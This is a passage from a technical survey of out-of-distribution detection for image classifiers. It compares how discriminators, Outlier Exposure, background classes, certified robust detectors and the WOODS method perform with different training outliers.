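If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, and the only goal is to catch them, then s1 is optimal. A deployed system usually also needs to avoid acting on wrong labels. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that can decline either kind of input. It rejects x when

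a (1 − c(x)) + b p(x|out)/p(x|in) > d,

where a is the cost of accepting a familiar input and labelling it wrongly, b is the cost of accepting an OOD input, and d is the cost of rejecting a familiar one. Setting a to zero leaves only the density ratio, which ranks inputs as s1 does. Setting b to zero leaves only the top class probability. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches the same kind of weighted sum from three different definitions of the problem.

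At any given threshold, s2 is a rule of this kind. Some rearranging shows that s2 is above t exactly when

(1 − c(x)) + tλ p(x|out)/p(x|in) < 1 − t.

For s3, the weight on the density ratio is (t − 1/K)λ instead of tλ, so s3 relies a little more on the classifier. s2 can be read as the probability that the input is familiar and its label is correct. No score does better than s2 if labelling an aeroplane "cat" is exactly as bad as labelling a dog "cat" and outliers arrive in the proportion assumed in training.

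The classifier's confidence alone can be a poor substitute for either combination. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a classifier that has learned every class except one. If all the known classes are equally likely for some group of inputs, the maximum softmax probability is the same across the group, however likely the missing class is for each input, so no threshold on it can pick out the inputs to reject.

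### A comparison under the same conditions

These results describe ideal networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that training can approach the ideal infinitely slowly, and that different methods may favour different solutions along the way. Two methods with the same ideal score can therefore perform differently, and measuring the difference requires an experiment.

For that experiment they used a 40-layer Wide ResNet for every network, with OpenImages as the training outliers and a weight of 1 on the outlier loss. They used the same training schedule throughout, except for energy fine-tuning, which started from the finished plain classifier and ran for ten passes through the data.

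The discriminator was trained both as a separate network and as a shared discriminator, which is one extra output on the classifier. The shared discriminator and the classifier use the same features up to the final layer. Unlike a background class, the extra output is not part of the softmax over the known classes. It has its own binary loss, and the two tasks are connected only through the shared features. Some networks for road scenes have the same two-headed design.

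The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The CIFAR-10 averages cover seven test sets: house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of artificial noise, CIFAR-100, Tiny Images (a broad collection of small web pictures) and faces. The CIFAR-100 averages leave out the faces, because "man" and "woman" are CIFAR-100 classes, and use CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set.

| Detector | Score | CIFAR-10 familiar: average | CIFAR-10 familiar: near OOD | CIFAR-100 familiar: average | CIFAR-100 familiar: near OOD |
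|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Maximum softmax | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Separate discriminator | s1 | 23.5 | 83.8 | 32.5 | 96.5 |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 19.6 | 77.5 | 31.9 | 95.3 |
| Background class | s1 | 18.8 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
| Energy fine-tuning | s1 | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| Background class | s2 | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | s2 | 16.0 | 58.8 | 33.0 | 82.7 |
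| Separate discriminator and classifier | s3 | 21.4 | 60.0 | 41.9 | 81.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |

On average, every method trained on outliers does far better than the plain classifier, and the separate discriminator more than halves the average error on both datasets. But the discriminator does much worse than the plain classifier on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it accepts 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with 60.4% for the plain classifier. With the datasets swapped, it accepts 96.5%, which is no better than the 95% accepted by guessing.

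Tiny Images show the same reversal. The separate discriminator accepts 66% of them when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and 84% when CIFAR-100 is, compared with 53% and 77% for the plain classifier. The discriminator leads on average because of its results on noise, classrooms, house numbers and faces, so a different choice of test sets could have put the plain classifier ahead.

The separate discriminator had learned its own task almost perfectly, accepting 0.00% of held-out OpenImages pictures in one setting and 0.02% in the other. But CIFAR-100 images look much more like CIFAR-10 than like shrunken OpenImages photographs, so a network can separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages without learning what distinguishes a CIFAR-10 truck from a CIFAR-100 pickup truck.

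The reversal depends on which outliers are used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiment using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection the CIFAR images came from. The shared discriminator then accepted only 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 62.9% for a plain classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, though, it still had no advantage, accepting 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images compared with the plain classifier's 82.0%.

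Four rows of the table have s1 as their ideal score and would be identical with unlimited data, yet their results on CIFAR-100 images range from 65.6% to 83.8%. Adding the classifier's confidence, as s2 and s3 do, brings near-OOD performance back to roughly the plain classifier's level. This worsens results on other OOD data only slightly for CIFAR-10, but more for CIFAR-100, where the classifier is less accurate. The shared discriminator accepts 11% of house numbers with s1 and 37% with s2, so s1 has the better average even though it fails on near OOD.

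The theoretical reason for using s2 does not explain this result, because FPR95 gives no credit for rejecting a familiar image that the classifier would mislabel. For pure OOD detection, s1 should do better. It does worse on CIFAR-10 because the test outliers differ from the training outliers, and the classifier's confidence provides information that does not depend on the choice of training outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with house numbers, which are a much worse match for the test outliers, the combined scores again usually did better than the discriminator.

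### How much the choice of method matters

Most differences between the outlier-trained methods are small. Over five runs with CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure averaged 15.5%, the background class with s2 16.0%, and the shared combination with s2 16.3%, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points. The shared discriminator alone averaged 20.5%, and the gap between it and the other three is too large to be chance.

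Bitterwolf and colleagues also averaged FPR95 over five settings: each of the two CIFAR datasets with each of the two outlier collections, and a set of ImageNet animals with the rest of ImageNet as outliers. No method was best in all five. The average was 60.8% for the plain classifier, 19.5% for Outlier Exposure, 18.9% for the shared discriminator and 18.4% for the shared combination with s2.

The weight given to the outliers can matter more than the choice of method. For Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, lowering this weight, λ, from 1 to 0.1 raised the average FPR95 from 35% to 52%. Most of the added error was on artificial noise and house numbers, which a well-trained detector rejects easily. On CIFAR-10, the same change made almost no difference.

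Liu and colleagues found that energy fine-tuning cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, from 8.5% for Outlier Exposure, but their test sets of textures, house numbers and scenes were all far OOD. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the same published models on a mixture that included CIFAR-100 and OpenImages, Outlier Exposure was slightly ahead, at 8.3% against 9.0%. Energy fine-tuning, an s1 method, therefore shows the same pattern as in the table, doing well on far OOD and less well on near OOD.

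### Why shared features help

Sharing features with the classifier lowers the discriminator's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 23.5% to 19.6%. This is again probably because the network learns features from the class labels that the binary task does not require.

Sharing features with a discriminator also improves the classifier's own outlier detection on CIFAR-10, even though the classifier uses the ordinary classification loss and isn't trained to be uncertain about outliers. Detection using its maximum softmax probability has an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 53% for the plain classifier. This result varies more between runs than the others, and on CIFAR-100 the classifier in the main experiment gained almost nothing. Accuracy rises by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is too little to matter.

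Bitterwolf and colleagues then combined the shared discriminator with the plain classifier, which was trained without outliers. On CIFAR-10 this pair had an average FPR95 of 16.0%, almost the same as the fully shared combination. On CIFAR-100 it had 33.4%, compared with 33.1% for the shared combination with the same score and 41.9% for two separate networks. Nearly all the benefit of sharing therefore comes from a better discriminator. Engineers who don't want to change a deployed classifier could train a discriminator that also learns the class labels, ignore its class predictions, and use it alongside the existing network.

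Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier tested a similar design. They trained a classifier on familiar images only, with an extra output that estimates the classifier's confidence, then fine-tuned that output with outliers. Fine-tuning lowered the output's FPR95, as they define it, from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on TinyImageNet, but only from 47.9% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100.

### When few images have labels

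A discriminator can learn from familiar images that have no class labels, and Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how much this helps. They kept the class labels of every tenth CIFAR training image and marked the rest only as familiar. Outlier Exposure used the 5,000 labelled images. The shared network used those for classification and all 50,000 for the discriminator. The outliers again came from OpenImages.

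| Familiar data | Method | Accuracy (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared discriminator, s1 | 86.7 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared discriminator and classifier, s2 | 86.7 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 38.1 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shared discriminator, s1 | 51.7 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shared discriminator and classifier, s2 | 51.7 | 70.8 |

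When trained on few labels, Outlier Exposure detects OOD images worse than a plain classifier trained on all the labels. The shared discriminator does far better, and its features also make the classifier about 14 points more accurate. With so few labels, using the classifier's confidence makes results worse, particularly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier is wrong almost half the time and multiplying by its confidence raises the error by 16 points.

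The comparison somewhat favors the discriminator, because Outlier Exposure lost 90% of its images as well as their labels. Engineers could try to recover some of that loss by having the classifier label the unlabeled images, which the experiment did not test. The comparison still represents a common situation, since a company may have millions of pictures from its own cameras and labels for only a few.

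### A separate discriminator with a guarantee

Sharing features between the discriminator and the classifier improves detection on ordinary images, but a small, independent discriminator is easier to prove things about. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) used one in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* to limit what an attacker can achieve by altering an OOD image.

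The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Outlier Exposure's AUROC fell from 91.1% on unaltered images to 0.9% when the attacker altered every outlier.

Meinke and colleagues combine a discriminator and a classifier with the formula that describes the ideal Outlier Exposure output:

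p(y|x) = p(in|x) p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

However badly an attacker fools the classifier, p(y|x, in) can't exceed one. The confidence of the combined system therefore can't exceed

((K − 1)/K) p(in|x) + 1/K.

With ten classes, if no permitted change can raise the discriminator's output above 0.2, none can raise the confidence above 0.28. This guarantee requires a proof only for the discriminator, so the classifier can be any network.

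The proof uses interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network. Suppose one unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. The highest result is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the discriminator's output for every image the attacker could produce. The intervals widen with each layer and become useless in a deep network, so the discriminator has only five layers. An earlier method, GOOD, applied the same technique to the whole classifier, which limited it to shallow networks and an accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10. The combined system reaches 95.0%, the same as a plain classifier.

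Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator with a loss that uses this upper limit instead of the actual output for each outlier. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with the Outlier Exposure loss on the combined output.

The discriminator gives low scores even to many familiar images because it has to allow for the worst case around every outlier. The correction is to multiply its odds by a constant, about 20 on CIFAR-10, which amounts to assuming that familiar images are 20 times as common as outliers. This improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. For example, an upper limit of 0.5 on the discriminator's output rises to 0.95, and the limit on the system's confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.96.

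The table gives AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. "Attacked" is the AUROC under the strongest attack the researchers could find, and "guaranteed" is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within the limit.

| Test outliers | Outlier Exposure: unaltered | Outlier Exposure: attacked | Discriminator alone: unaltered | Discriminator alone: guaranteed | Combined: unaltered | Combined: guaranteed |
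|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| House numbers | 97.3 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| Classrooms | 100.0 | 2.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| Smooth noise | 99.9 | 1.5 | 59.2 | 49.7 | 99.9 | 38.2 |

The discriminator alone detects ordinary outliers poorly, as might be expected of a small network trained for the worst case. In the combined system, the classifier detects unaltered outliers, and the discriminator limits the damage when someone attacks the classifier. A guaranteed value near 50% is an improvement over a detector that an attacker can push to almost zero, even though 50% sounds like guessing.

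The guaranteed AUROC is higher for the ImageNet animals, at 57% to 67% against flowers, aircraft and cars, and lower for CIFAR-100, at 9% to 23%. A larger attack reduces the guarantees only moderately. When the attacker could change each pixel by about 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 46.1% to 39.2%.

Training the classifier together with the frozen discriminator is optional. Meinke and colleagues attached the discriminator to an Outlier Exposure classifier that they had trained separately. The guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 44.7%, compared with 46.1% for joint training. The classifier's accuracy did not change, because the formula never changes which class has the highest probability. Adding a discriminator this way would suit a system that is too expensive to retrain. The discriminator takes up less than a third as much memory as the classifier.

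At a practical threshold, set to accept 95% of familiar images, the combined CIFAR-10 detector offers almost no protection. Attacks got at least 98.7% of outliers past it on all four test sets. The guaranteed AUROC means that altered outliers score below many of the familiar images, but a threshold strict enough to stop them would also reject many familiar images. The discriminator alone does slightly better. It is guaranteed to accept no more than 85% of altered house numbers, but it already accepts 77% of unaltered ones. The guarantee also covers only altered outliers, so an attacker can still change a familiar image to make the system mislabel or reject it.

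### Confidence far from the outliers

Certification covers only a small neighbourhood around each outlier. But Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers almost always become confident far from all the training data. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue that training a classifier towards equal probabilities on outliers doesn't solve this, and that a background class, which they call a "reject" class, is better.

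A ReLU classifier stays uncertain far from its training data only if, in every direction, at least two classes tie exactly for the fastest-growing logit. The Outlier Exposure loss trains the classifier to give equal probabilities on outliers, but doesn't enforce a tie beyond them. A classifier with a reject class doesn't need a tie, because the reject logit can grow fastest. For example, if the logits for "cat", "dog" and "reject" grow by 3, 1 and 4 per unit of distance, the network becomes increasingly confident that it should reject the input.

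Vernekar and colleagues tested this with points on a plane. The familiar data were two round clusters centred 20 units apart, the training outliers lay just outside the clusters, and the test outliers filled a square 100 units wide. The classifier trained to give outliers equal class probabilities was highly confident about many distant points, while the classifier with a reject class rejected them. When the training outliers filled the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better. Vernekar and colleagues also say they can't prove that a reject class will always have the fastest-growing logit.

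Meinke and colleagues found the predicted failure in image classifiers. They started from CIFAR-100 images and moved in random directions, well outside the range of valid pixels. An Outlier Exposure network that had low confidence on the original images became almost fully confident far from them. Their own system avoids this by forcing all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The features entering that layer come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative. As an input moves outward and any of these features grows, the discriminator's output falls towards zero and the whole system's confidence falls towards 1/K. A ReLU discriminator without this constraint on its weights would not have this protection. The proof assumes that at least one feature keeps growing, which held in every case they checked.

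The argument for a reject class is weaker for valid images, because pixel values are bounded and a large photograph collection covers much more than the edge of the familiar data. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, Outlier Exposure and the background class both rejected nearly all artificial noise, although neither had trained on any. Outlier Exposure had the lower average error on CIFAR-10. Vernekar's argument for a reject class is strongest where inputs have no fixed range, as with many sensor readings, or where the only available outliers lie close to the familiar data.

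## How the training outliers decide what is detected later

A discriminator can reject nearly all of its training outliers and still accept most outliers of another kind. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this when they trained one with OpenImages as the outliers and tested it on CIFAR-100. The formula for the ideal discriminator explains why this can happen. To find out how often it does, researchers keep the familiar data fixed, change the training outliers and measure which outliers the discriminator then detects.

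### The three-dataset test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) ran the broadest experiment of this kind in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, the first version of the paper that proposed the three-dataset test. For each familiar dataset, such as CIFAR-10, they used one outlier set and some held-out familiar images to fit the rule that accepts or rejects inputs. They then measured the rule's accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, on new images from the familiar dataset and images from a third dataset.

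They repeated this for every compatible combination of three datasets, 308 in all. For comparison, they ran 46 evaluations of the older kind, in which the training and test outliers come from the same dataset. The familiar datasets ranged from handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and larger photographs.

The detectors differ greatly in how much they learn from the outliers. The binary classifier fits a whole network to them. Softmax thresholding fits only a threshold. ODIN also fits how much to rescale the softmax and how much to change the input. Other methods lie in between, such as a linear classifier whose input is either the logits or the distances from an image to its nearest training images.

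The binary classifier was almost perfect with two datasets after a few passes through the data, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% when a third was added. This average was the same for two quite different architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Shafaei and colleagues found that two-dataset results were generally most misleading for the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers.

The classifier's uncertainty did not do well. Shafaei and colleagues plot the average accuracy of softmax thresholding without giving the figure, but they report that a much cruder method beat it in both kinds of evaluation. The cruder method measures the pixel-by-pixel distance from an image to the most similar training image. It also beat an ensemble of five networks. ODIN was the most accurate detector on the larger and more varied photographs, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

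The variety of the familiar data also mattered. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, but most methods were much less accurate on CIFAR-100. It has ten times as many classes, so the familiar data includes a wider range of images and fewer fall outside it.

The 68% is arguably unfair to the binary classifier, because the average gives every outlier set the same weight. A photograph detector trained with only handwritten digits as outliers counts as much as one trained with TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object. Nobody who wanted to detect unfamiliar photographs would choose digits as the only outliers, and methods such as Outlier Exposure are meant for large, varied collections. A narrow outlier set also harms a method that trains a whole network on it more than one that only learns a threshold from it.

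The objection is valid, because the 68% is a poor forecast of how a binary classifier would perform with well-chosen outliers. Shafaei and colleagues themselves advise using the most varied set available. But their average does measure how much a poor choice of outliers reduces a method's performance, which is useful because an engineer can't be sure beforehand that the choice is a good one.

### The same familiar data with different outliers

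Averages over hundreds of combinations don't show which outliers work. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* reports a simpler experiment that uses only two datasets for training, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). Each takes a turn as the familiar data while the other supplies the outliers, and the classifier learns to give every class equal probability on those outliers. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the maximum softmax probability, on test outliers that neither classifier trained on. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and other scenes.

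| Familiar data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary training | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Random noise | 97.2 | 96.7 |

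Both classifiers learned to reject their own training outliers almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.2% or less. The house-number classifier also detected all the other outliers, but the CIFAR-10 classifier did not get any better at detecting outliers it had not trained on.

The paper's explanation is that house numbers don't cover the other kinds of outlier. Another possible explanation is that the easiest thing to learn is what a house number looks like, whether house numbers are the familiar data or the training outliers. If they are the familiar data and assorted animals and vehicles are the outliers, the model learns to reject anything that doesn't look like a house number, including bedrooms and trucks. If the roles are reversed, it learns to reject only what looks like a house number, so it accepts a bedroom as familiar.

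Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the harder direction with a newer network, again using house numbers as the only outliers for CIFAR-10. They had also trained the same kind of shared discriminator on OpenImages and on 80 Million Tiny Images, so their results cover three outlier sources. The table gives FPR95 in per cent on the five test sets that were not used to train any of the three discriminators. The column marked "with confidence" gives results for the score called s2 earlier, which is the discriminator's output multiplied by the classifier's top class probability.

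| Test outliers | Plain classifier | House numbers | House numbers, with confidence | OpenImages | Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 52.7 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Uniform noise | 75.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Smooth noise | 62.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 77.5 | 24.7 |
| Faces | 83.8 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 67.5 | 71.7 | 40.4 | 15.7 | 5.3 |

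The discriminator trained on house numbers rejects every held-out house number but accepts every image of uniform noise. On average, it detects outliers less well than a classifier trained without them. Its AUROC for classrooms is 37%, so it tends to rate a classroom as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph. It does detect smooth noise, perhaps because blurred patches of colour look more like a close-up of a house number than a photograph of an animal.

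Outlier Exposure did little better with the same outliers, averaging 64.9% over the five test sets, less than three points below the plain classifier. Combining the discriminator with the classifier's confidence corrected the discriminator's failures on classrooms and uniform noise, but only brought it to about the plain classifier's level on CIFAR-100 and faces. With outliers this poor, the combination's ability to detect unfamiliar ordinary photographs seems to come mostly from the classifier.

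Tiny Images did best, but it had an advantage because CIFAR-10's pictures came from that collection. A network can tell CIFAR-10 pictures from shrunken OpenImages photographs by their general look. It can't do that with Tiny Images, so it has to learn more about what the pictures show. The runs with Tiny Images also used less image distortion in training, which may account for some of the difference.

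Engineers need a replacement for Tiny Images, because its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that the replacement should be large and varied and consist mainly of natural images. OpenImages meets all three requirements, but its failure on CIFAR-100 suggests that detecting near-OOD data also requires some outliers that are hard to tell from the familiar images.

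### Why close outliers teach more

A small experiment with points on a plane shows the advantage of close outliers. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, the familiar data formed two classes near the centre of a square 100 units wide, and a classifier was trained to give uncertain predictions for 100 outlier points. When the outliers were scattered over the whole square, the classifier was still confident in large areas next to the familiar data. When they came from a smaller square, 40 units wide, it was confident only around the familiar points and uncertain everywhere else, even in parts of the large square that contained no training outliers.

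The smaller square has about a sixth of the area, so the same 100 points are about six times as dense where the boundary has to go. With enough points, the whole square would have worked equally well, but no collection of images could fill a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers hope that a boundary learned close to the familiar data will extend outwards without training points there.

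In the experiment by Vernekar and colleagues described earlier, the boundary did not extend outwards, and the classifier was highly confident about many distant points. The results are compatible because the 40-unit square surrounded the familiar data with a wide band of outliers, while Vernekar's outliers formed a thin shell just outside the clusters. A thin shell determines where the boundary lies but does not constrain the network's output beyond the shell. This is a reason to use some distant outliers as well as close ones.

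In the same paper, training the house-number classifier with real photographs from TinyImageNet or LSUN as outliers improved detection more than training it with artificial noise. So for images, a "close" outlier has to be at least as close to the classifier's normal inputs as another photograph is.

### Outliers that resemble the test data

Li and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of outliers is enough. They trained a ResNet-18 with three outputs, one for keyboards, one for porcupines and one for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for the third. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes and compared the results with each class's similarity to the training classes, measured using the language model BERT's embeddings of the class names.

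The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that an added class is useful only if its training examples closely resemble the outliers that arrive later. They consider this unrealistic for problems like autonomous driving, where each surprise is different.

The pattern is convincing, but the experiment is a hard test for the extra class. Two kinds of object are a very small sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. Hamsters would also be difficult for any detector here, because they are near-OOD whatever the training outliers are. Similarity between names is a rough guide to similarity between pictures. For example, "mouse" is close to "keyboard" as a word, but the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals. The result shows that not just any outliers will work, but it doesn't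 show how well the extra class would perform if trained on a thousand varied kinds of object.

Li and colleagues' work on features provides a stronger argument. The feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. Those directions came from networks trained on all of ImageNet, so a lack of variety in the familiar data can't be the reason. If no small set of features suits every kind of outlier, a detector that learns to rely on the few that suit its training outliers will overlook features it needs for other kinds. More varied outliers should force it to use more features, though Li and colleagues did not test whether that is enough.

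### Small outlier sets that worked

Other researchers have had good results, some with far fewer outliers than these failures would suggest are needed. Hendrycks and colleagues had already shown that training on large, varied sets can carry over to new datasets, because they tested Outlier Exposure on outliers it had not been trained on. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) treated one ImageNet class as normal and other classes as anomalies. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal class from only 64 random photographs beat the best specialised anomaly detectors of the time. The follow-up study *Exposing Outlier Exposure* reached an AUROC of 79.3% with a single well-chosen outlier.

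These results don't contradict the failure with house numbers. When the familiar data are narrow, such as photographs of one kind of animal, the easiest way to separate them from 64 assorted photographs is to learn what that animal looks like. The house-number classifier, which caught everything, was in a similar situation. The test anomalies were also ordinary photographs, like the training outliers. When the familiar data are varied, a handful of outliers constrains the network much less.

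Pretraining can reduce the number of training outliers needed, even for varied data. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Without any training outliers, the AUROC was about 96%. One image from each of the ten outlier classes raised it to 98.7%, and ten from each raised it to 99.5%. These images came from the same classes that the detector was tested on, so the experiment shows that a few examples are enough when the outlier classes are known in advance. It doesn't show how well the detector would handle a class that nobody expected.

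*Anomalous Sound Detection as a Simple Binary Classification Problem with Careful Selection of Proxy Outlier Examples* (Primus, Haunschmid and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from outside photography. The task was to recognise a faulty machine from its sound, given recordings only of machines in good order. Primus and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate one machine's normal recordings from recordings of other things, and came third in a 2020 competition. The most informative outliers were similar sounds recorded under the same conditions. When no such recordings existed, a more varied set of outliers was better.

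This result fits both the success of Tiny Images and the earlier evidence on incidental cues. If all the outliers come from another microphone or another room, a network can separate them by background noise without using the machine's sound. It would then classify a faulty machine in the usual room as normal. If the recording conditions match, the outliers differ from the normal data only in the machine sounds.

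### Harm to the recognition of familiar classes

Training a classifier on outliers can also make it worse at recognising familiar classes when their appearance changes. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with Outlier Exposure, using TIN-597, a set of small photographs, as the outliers. Detection improved on most datasets that contain new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers.

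They then tested both networks on familiar classes under covariate shift. The test sets were STL-10, without the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks; CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes; and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, averaged over three training runs. It also made the network less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

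Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the training objective, which trains the network to be uncertain about a very wide range of images. A photograph of a cat in fog may fall within that range. Their choice of outliers may have made the effect larger, because TIN-597, like STL-10 and much of CINIC-10, comes from ImageNet. If the network learned to be uncertain about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet picture, it would do badly on a cat picture from ImageNet.

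Other experiments didn't find this loss of accuracy on ordinary images. With OpenImages as the outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy for Outlier Exposure and 95.2% for the plain classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also barely changed in the house-number experiment described above. But neither study tested the more worrying part of the finding, the loss of accuracy under covariate shift.

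A separate discriminator avoids this harm because the classifier never sees the outliers. But a discriminator that has learned to reject shrunken ImageNet pictures may reject the ImageNet cat before the classifier can label it, so the user would still lose a correct label.

### Learning from the inputs a deployed system receives

If the best training outliers are those that resemble the outliers the classifier will meet later, an obvious source is the input it receives once deployed. That input includes unfamiliar pictures that nobody has to collect, but they are unlabelled and mixed with familiar ones.

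Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, propose a method called WOODS that learns from this mixture. Let π be the share of OOD inputs in it. Then

share of all inputs accepted = (1 − π) × (share of familiar inputs accepted) + π × (share of OOD inputs accepted).

Suppose the cat-and-dog system receives 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. It then accepts 855 of the 900 cats and dogs. If it accepts 865 photographs in total, 10 of them must be OOD, and if it accepts 900, 45 must be. So we can compare detectors that have the same acceptance rate for familiar images without knowing which photographs are OOD, because the better detector accepts fewer photographs overall.

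WOODS therefore trains the network to accept as little of the mixture as possible, under two constraints. The network may reject at most a share α of the labelled familiar images, and its classification loss must stay below a limit τ. In the experiments, α was 5% and τ was twice the loss of the original classifier. After each pass through the data, training raises the penalty on any constraint the network still violates by more than a small tolerance. The main version of WOODS uses the classifier's energy as its score, with a threshold of zero.

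Katz-Samuels and colleagues also prove an error bound. With n labelled familiar images and m unlabelled ones, the detector's loss on OOD inputs is, with high probability, at most

best achievable loss + c (ε_n + ε_m) / π,

where c is a constant. The terms ε_n and ε_m shrink as the samples grow, provided the family of possible networks is not too flexible. Dividing by π means that rare outliers are expensive. If 5% of the inputs are OOD, the extra term is 20 times as large as it would be for a pure set of outliers of the same size.

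The bound is more useful as a guide to what matters than as a guarantee. It covers two-class classifiers and uses a smooth loss in place of a count of errors. Deep networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, so the ε terms need not shrink. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that penalties on large weights, a low learning rate and the need to keep classifying well limit this flexibility in practice. The most important limitation is that the bound applies only to the outliers in the mixture, and not to different kinds that appear later.

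The experiments show how much that last condition matters. The familiar data were CIFAR-100, and 10% of the simulated mixture was OOD. In the "same source" column, the outliers in the mixture came from the dataset used for testing, and a new network was trained for each test set. In the "other source" column, they came from 300,000 random images from Tiny Images. Each figure is the FPR95, in per cent, averaged over test sets of house numbers, textures, places and two versions of LSUN.

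| Method | Same source | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, no outliers | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Energy, no outliers | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.9 | 73.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 19.7 | 62.7 |
| WOODS, energy score | 11.5 | 54.3 |
| WOODS, discriminator | 7.8 | Not reported |

Even methods that were not designed for a mixture do well when the training outliers come from the right source, but the best of them still accepts more than half the test images when the outliers come from another source. The difference between the columns is much larger than any difference between the trained methods in the first column.

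WOODS handles the familiar images hidden in the mixture better than the other methods do. Outlier Exposure treats the whole mixture as outliers, so in this test it trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on familiar images, which make up nine out of ten images in the mixture. In the same-source tests, its classification accuracy fell from 76.0% to 71.7%, compared with 74.8% for WOODS.

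WOODS's advantage over Outlier Exposure depends on the mixture being impure. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied the share of random images in the mixture from 5% to 100%. At 5%, the average FPR95 on the five test sets was 75.4% for Outlier Exposure and 59.1% for WOODS. At 100%, where the outliers are clean, it was 45.0% for Outlier Exposure and 46.6% for WOODS. An engineer who already has a clean and varied set of outliers gains nothing from the more complicated WOODS, at least on this measure.

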